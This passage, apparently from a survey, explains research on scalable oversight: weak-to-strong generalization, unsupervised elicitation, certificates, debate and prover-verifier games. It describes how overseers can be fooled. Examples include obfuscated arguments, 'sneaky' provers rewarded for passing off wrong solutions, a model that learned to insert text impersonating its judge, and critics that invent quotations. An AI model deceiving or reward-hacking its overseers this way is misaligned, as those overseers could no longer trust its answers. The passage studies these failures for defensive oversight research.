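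Training could still favor a truthful model if it is much simpler than the imitator. Suppose that training chose the model with the shortest total description, counting both the program and the bits needed to record the labels using its predictions. If 500 labels are wrong, recording the labels takes about 2,860 bits with the truthful model and none with the imitator, so the truthful program must be at least that much shorter. If only 10 are wrong, a difference of about 114 bits is enough. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, but the calculation shows how a preference for truthful models could survive a few errors.

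Christiano and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain why they consider labeling errors the lesser obstacle. If a training method favored the direct translator when every label was correct, it would still do so if few enough were wrong. They suggest several ways to keep errors rare. Overseers could penalize an answer only if they are confident that another is better. AI critics could point out possible mistakes, so that overseers leave doubtful cases unlabeled. Developers could also recheck the few examples that affect the reporter unusually strongly.

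### Weak supervisors and strong students

To study imitation experimentally, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small language model. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
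3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student recovers none of this gap if it copies its supervisor perfectly, including the errors.

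Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the chess puzzles, models had to find the best move, and in reward modeling they had to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Best improvement found |
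|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, with a loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some students close to the supervisor in size | Higher when models of intermediate size pass on the labels |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points higher after extra training on the conversations |

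Student models outperformed the weaker supervisor models that labeled their training data in almost every setting, which would not happen if they only imitated those labels. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels, helped most on language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The median share of the performance gap recovered there rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, where the gap is between the supervisor and the same student trained on correct labels. The added term made results slightly worse for smaller students.

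Students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer than smaller ones did. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

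Burns and colleagues then tested whether it matters if the supervisor's errors are predictable or random. In one experiment, they built supervisors from a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly. The student became barely more accurate than its supervisor. When they replaced these labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than the labels.

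A student capable of giving the right answer can still learn to repeat its supervisor's. In a more extreme test, every question included the supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate the supervisor by copying. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss.

This matters for human overseers because future models may be very good at predicting what people think. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because the students in the main experiments had not learned to predict small language models. They add that the students had probably read human writing about many of the tasks, which could make the relevant knowledge unusually easy to elicit.

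An experiment with images avoided the second problem. The student had learned from images without any labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet classified 56.6% of test images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap. So elicitation can work on knowledge that a model did not get from human descriptions of the task.

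Students trained on a supervisor's labels are not always more accurate than the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on data that differed from the supervisor's training data. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

Theoretical work also finds limits. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimate, one that approaches the true function as the data grow. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is. It also recommends against training the student too long, because it can overfit to the supervisor's mistakes.

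One response is to train only on the labels that are likely to be right. Burns and colleagues kept only the examples on which the supervisor was most confident, but this helped only when the labels were very inaccurate (about 60% correct), and the benefit was gone by 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which labels to trust, because a supervisor that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar data can make the student's training fail.

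### Training on easy questions only

Overseers could avoid many mistakes by labeling only questions they find easy, and hope that the model also learns to answer hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions on school and college science, arithmetic word problems, and trivia that requires combining several facts. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including grade level, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

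For each measure, they compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after it had seen easy examples, hard examples or none. Their score is

(easy − none) / (hard − none).

The measure is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones, and 0% if they do not help at all. Its baseline is the untrained strong model, whereas the measure that Burns and colleagues used takes a weaker supervisor as its baseline.

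The main model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, had only 8 or 10 examples in its prompt. Across the six human measures of difficulty, easy examples gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of hard ones. Easy and hard examples showed no clear difference in benefit on school science or on college science and mathematics. Results were similar for most tasks when the researchers adjusted the model's weights instead of putting examples in the prompt.

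Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones if the hard ones have less reliable labels. Hase and colleagues simulated labeling errors, assuming they were twice as common on hard questions. In their test on college questions, training on easy ones gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that mistakes that follow a pattern might do more damage than simulated errors.

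The benefit shrinks when the gap in difficulty is large. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit of college examples, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Results were less encouraging in chess, where Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles with correct labels and tested them on harder ones. The models improved on average and on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

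Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples bring out knowledge a model already has instead of teaching it new skills. If they are right, easy labels will help on hard questions only when the model can already answer them, and would not teach it to solve an intractable problem it has no method for. The SAT networks had no earlier training when they learned from small formulas, and most of them did much worse on larger ones.

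### Training without labels

A model that already has the right concept might not need an overseer's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which trains a model on labels that it generates itself. The method looks for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For a set of questions x_i with labels y_i, the score is

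α × (sum over i of log P(y_i given x_i and all the other labeled questions)) − (number of contradictions).

P is the model's probability, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, giving every question the same label could score well. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be correct.

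Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few questions, typically eight.
2. Pick another question and choose the label that the model considers most likely, given the existing ones.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the changes if they raise the score. If they lower it, keep them only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

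This method worked as well as training on correct labels for recognizing true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions and for recognizing correct solutions to arithmetic problems. On a third task, judging which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless, it beat training on labels from paid annotators. The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected the correct labels had leaked, so they deleted those labels from their files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

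They also tested the method on a task that models do better than people, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators, the potential overseers here, were right about 60% of the time. The method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did much worse.

In the largest test, Wen and colleagues used the method to train a reward model, which then scored the responses of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet during its training. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. But these evaluation scores came from a different reward model, developed for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with that model, not whether the responses were correct.

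The method failed most clearly in a test that Wen and colleagues designed. They imagined an overseer who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. It can find a concept that is prominent in the model, but not an arbitrary preference like this one.

The method could also find the wrong prominent concept. A human simulator's answers may be easy to predict from one another and free of simple contradictions, so a high score does not rule out a human simulator. On the questions about misconceptions, the method found the true answers instead of the popular ones, which is some evidence against this worry. However, people have written down the truth about these misconceptions many times, so the model could have learned it from text, and the result is weaker evidence about truths that people have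 never recognized.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as a preference for labels that have a short description under the pretrained model. This preference helps most when the model closely approximates the process that produced the data. A language model's data comes largely from people writing, so an error that most people share could also have a short description.

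### Tests with known answers

The researchers who ran these experiments knew the correct answers and needed them to measure success. Both formulas for the share of a gap recovered require a model trained on correct labels for the hard task, so researchers can't calculate either one for questions that no one can answer.

Correct labels can also influence the choice of method. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct labels many times while developing their methods. To limit this influence, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. An overseer without correct labels could not have compared the methods this way, and their results differed greatly. The confidence loss greatly improved results on most language tasks but reduced accuracy on some, and passing labels through intermediate models helped in chess but not in reward modeling.

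Hase and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions and answers during pretraining, in which case the models could have recalled those answers without generalizing from easy questions to hard ones.

Wen and colleagues' search uses no correct labels, but they needed correct labels to find out that it succeeded on arithmetic and failed on poems. An overseer without them would have had only the coherence score, which can be high for labels that are consistently wrong.

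## Can overseers check answers that they cannot compute?

An overseer who cannot factor a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Rewarding a model for the factors, rather than for a claim about the number, therefore gives a correct training signal even when the overseer doesn't know the answer. This only works for questions whose answers have short certificates, which are proofs the overseer can check quickly. For other questions, researchers have proposed having models debate before a judge, and experiments with weak judges have had mixed results.

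### Rewarding the certificate

A network that checks only small squares would wrongly label 1,031,316,053, which is 1,009² × 1,013, as squarefree, and an overseer who could not factor the number would not notice the error. The overseer could instead reward answers that come with evidence. For "not squarefree", the model would have to give a number greater than 1 whose square divides the original, such as 1,009. For "squarefree", it would have to list different primes whose product is the original. A computer can check either answer quickly, because division, multiplication and testing whether a number is prime are all fast.

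The odd-or-even rule gives the right verdict for 70% of numbers, but it gets no reward here because it produces no factors. A model that can only test for divisibility by 4 is rewarded on a quarter of all numbers, and has to find other factors to get more reward. Training no longer reinforces a statistical feature that predicts the answer unless the feature also helps the model find a certificate.

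The overseer also needs no labels, so training can include numbers that nobody has factored. A solver's timeouts cannot add false labels, and a model gains nothing by imitating the overseer's mistakes. Skenderi and colleagues trained their SAT networks this way. Under the same kind of reward, GPT-5 would have received nothing when it correctly answered "does not terminate" but gave an invalid witness.

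Certificates do not make the problem easier to solve. If a number is the product of two random 300-digit primes, a model will almost never find a factor, so the reward is almost always zero and training has nothing to reinforce. If the model fails to find a certificate, the answer also remains unknown.

### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, generalized this idea. In their framework, a model gives an answer and then responds to questions from a verifier, a fast program that people have written and analyzed. The verifier must meet two conditions:

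- Completeness: for every input, some prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- Soundness: no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a wrong answer with probability above a small number s.

A model's verifiability is the probability β that it convinces the verifier on an input drawn from a given distribution. The model's answers are then correct with probability at least β − s, where s bounds the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Verifiability is an average over inputs, but the bound s holds for every input. A user can therefore check a particular answer by running the verifier on it, whereas a 90% benchmark score guarantees nothing about that answer.

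The greatest common divisor is a simple example. To prove that 15 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 45, a model can output the equation 15 = 45 − 30 and show that 15 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 30 and 45 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor is larger than 15. Charton's base-10 network would output 5 for this pair. No such proof exists for 5, because adding and subtracting multiples of 30 and 45 always gives a multiple of 15, and 5 is not one.

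Amit and colleagues proposed two ways to train such models. One trains the model to imitate records of successful conversations with the verifier. The other rewards the model whenever it convinces the verifier. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common method, as an implementation of the second. According to Papernotes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a model that learned from annotated records reached 96% verifiability on greatest common divisors.

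### Where certificates run out

No known form of certificate stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. A problem about Pythagorean triples shows how long certificates can get. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether one can color every positive whole number red or blue without making any triple a single color.

The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be given one of two colors so that no Pythagorean triple is all one color. The certificate is the list of 7,824 colors, which fits in one kilobyte. No such coloring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved this in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* by running a SAT solver on 800 processor cores for about two days. Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, but anyone can reconstruct it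 from a 68-gigabyte compressed version that they published.

Checking such a proof can take longer than generating it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that regenerating the proof took 508 days of processor time, and confirming it with a formally verified checker took 2,608 days. A much shorter proof may exist, but nobody has found one.

Many practical questions have no formal checker. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that as AI systems take on broader tasks, it becomes harder to write automatic rewards that capture everything that matters. For example, no program can determine whether a contract does what its parties intended. A lawyer could read one contract in full, but not every contract that a model writes during training.

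### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue with each other. Both models answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who wins. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count all the primes up to 64. There are 18, but Alice claims there are 19. In each round, she must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong.

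| Range | Alice's count | How she splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 49–50 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 49 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 49 is prime. The judge finds that 49 = 7 × 7, so Bob wins. If Alice had said 18 and split her count honestly, Bob would have had no false claim to attack. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the number of primes with up to 100 digits would take only about 332 rounds.

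Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters, Alice and Bob, play perfectly. If only Alice speaks, she has to give a certificate that the judge can check, so debate covers NP. If Bob can reply, Alice's statement has to survive every possible reply. Each further exchange extends the range, and a polynomial number of exchanges covers all of PSPACE.

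PSPACE includes unsatisfiability. Suppose Alice claims that nobody can color the numbers up to 7,825 without a single-colored triple. Bob can refute her by giving such a coloring, and if he can't, she wins without a 200-terabyte proof. But his failure is good evidence only if he would have found such a coloring had one existed. The theorem ensures this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob also needs a lot of computing power in the prime-counting game, because he has to know which half is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes about 2^(n/2) steps.

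"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. When two debaters competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

For problems with exact mathematical definitions, a fast verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful prover. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this theorem fails if the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgment. One way to address this is to have two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies which computations that consult a black box can still be proved efficiently by a single prover.

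### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

RSA-2048 illustrates the problem. It is a 617-digit number that is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because it has none below a number X and none above X. The honest debater can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But working out which one, and repeating this for smaller and smaller ranges, would amount to factoring the number.

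If the honest debater guesses, the debate almost always ends at a range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest side's proof must contain a mistake. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater says the other's is wrong but cannot say where. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks a step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, and has to check 500 different steps for a 50% chance.

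Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. Their physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that would support the answer and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After doing this many times, the debater has some false subclaims to build on and doesn't need to know which ones are false.

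Researchers studying debate between AI systems concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. This is a serious restriction because an expert may have good reason to be confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

### Debates for debaters with limited computing power

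Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by requiring the full argument in writing. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

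Another version allows for people who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she considers its methods flawed. She estimates the share of people who would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects to her estimate, the judge asks several people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to it. This takes few judgments only if small changes in people's answers would not greatly change the final conclusion.

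The main assumption is that a complete argument exists in a form people could check, and that a model can write it out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may fail. An argument short enough for an AI system to check can be impossibly long once it is broken into steps that people can judge. The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if those judgments are sometimes wrong.

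*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced prover-estimator debate, a protocol that does not require the full argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, and does not have to find an error. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in turn, and the process continues until a person can judge what remains. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was and whether she got the direction right.

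Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error the same way in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an error she can't locate.

Bob's strategy resembles the predictor in the regularity lemma, with Alice acting as the test. With a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, Bob can always find probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth. But the multiple grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim can have only a few subclaims.

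To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, we must also assume that she can answer every subclaim that could come up and that her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ.

For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and we claim that most do. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn this claim, so ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the argument always fails.

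Alice's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With five levels, this is about 1/4,000 for the claim about the drug and one trillionth for the 100-step chain. Alice therefore earns almost nothing for a fragile argument, even if it is correct. The protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting honest ones that look the same. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error that an earlier definition of stability had caused in the main theorem.

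These theorems show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that early work on debate assumed the AI could already solve the problem, and argues that oversight research should focus on learning.

### Training a model to be easy to check

A model can also learn to write answers that a weaker system finds easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied this using school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

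The researchers then trained two models against each other. The verifier, a small model, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover typically took about 1,000 times as much computing power to train. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. In each new round, the verifier trained on examples from earlier provers.

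Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. By the end, people judged the helpful solutions as well as they had judged solutions from before training, and more of the solutions were correct. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

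Larger verifiers were generally harder to fool. When the verifier was 100 times smaller than the prover, none of the attacks that the researchers tried succeeded after the first round, but when it was 1,000 times smaller, some attacks succeeded until the fourth round. Training was unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

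Unlike the verifier that Amit and colleagues describe, this one has no proof of soundness. It also needs correct answers during training, so it applies directly only to problems that somebody can already solve. The next table compares what each method covers.

| Method | Questions it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates and self-proving models | Those for which people can write a sound checking program | The model can find the evidence |
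| Original debate | All of PSPACE, including unsatisfiability | Both debaters play perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Those that people could settle by reading a complete argument | A model can write the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | Those with arguments too long to write out | The argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim |
| Prover-verifier games | Those similar to problems with known answers | The verifier's skill carries over to new problems |

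None of these methods can settle every case of the halting problem, because some programs run forever without any proof that they do.

### Does debate help weaker judges?

Early debate experiments often used questions about a story that the judge could not see. Debate tended to help, but the debaters could quote the story, and a verified quotation works much like a certificate. When judges had all the relevant information, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer directly. Many studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

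*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, the same model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the judge improved compared with consultancy, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

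| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less after the critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so almost all of the benefit came from the first critique.

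Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only modestly above it. The accuracy of weighted group votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

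Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Larger panels of AI judges did not help significantly. When identical models discussed a case, those in the minority changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

Less adversarial formats may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by an average of 6.3% but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from only one pair of arguing models.

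None of these experiments trained the debating models on the judge's decisions. Such training is a harder test because it rewards a model for any way of fooling the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

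Adding a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which matters because an overseer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

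These gains depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate with long critiques, because the judge was biased toward longer text. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply improved the weaker judge's decisions, although it made no difference with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

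In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the correct answers during training. It learned to recognize whether a solution was right but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.
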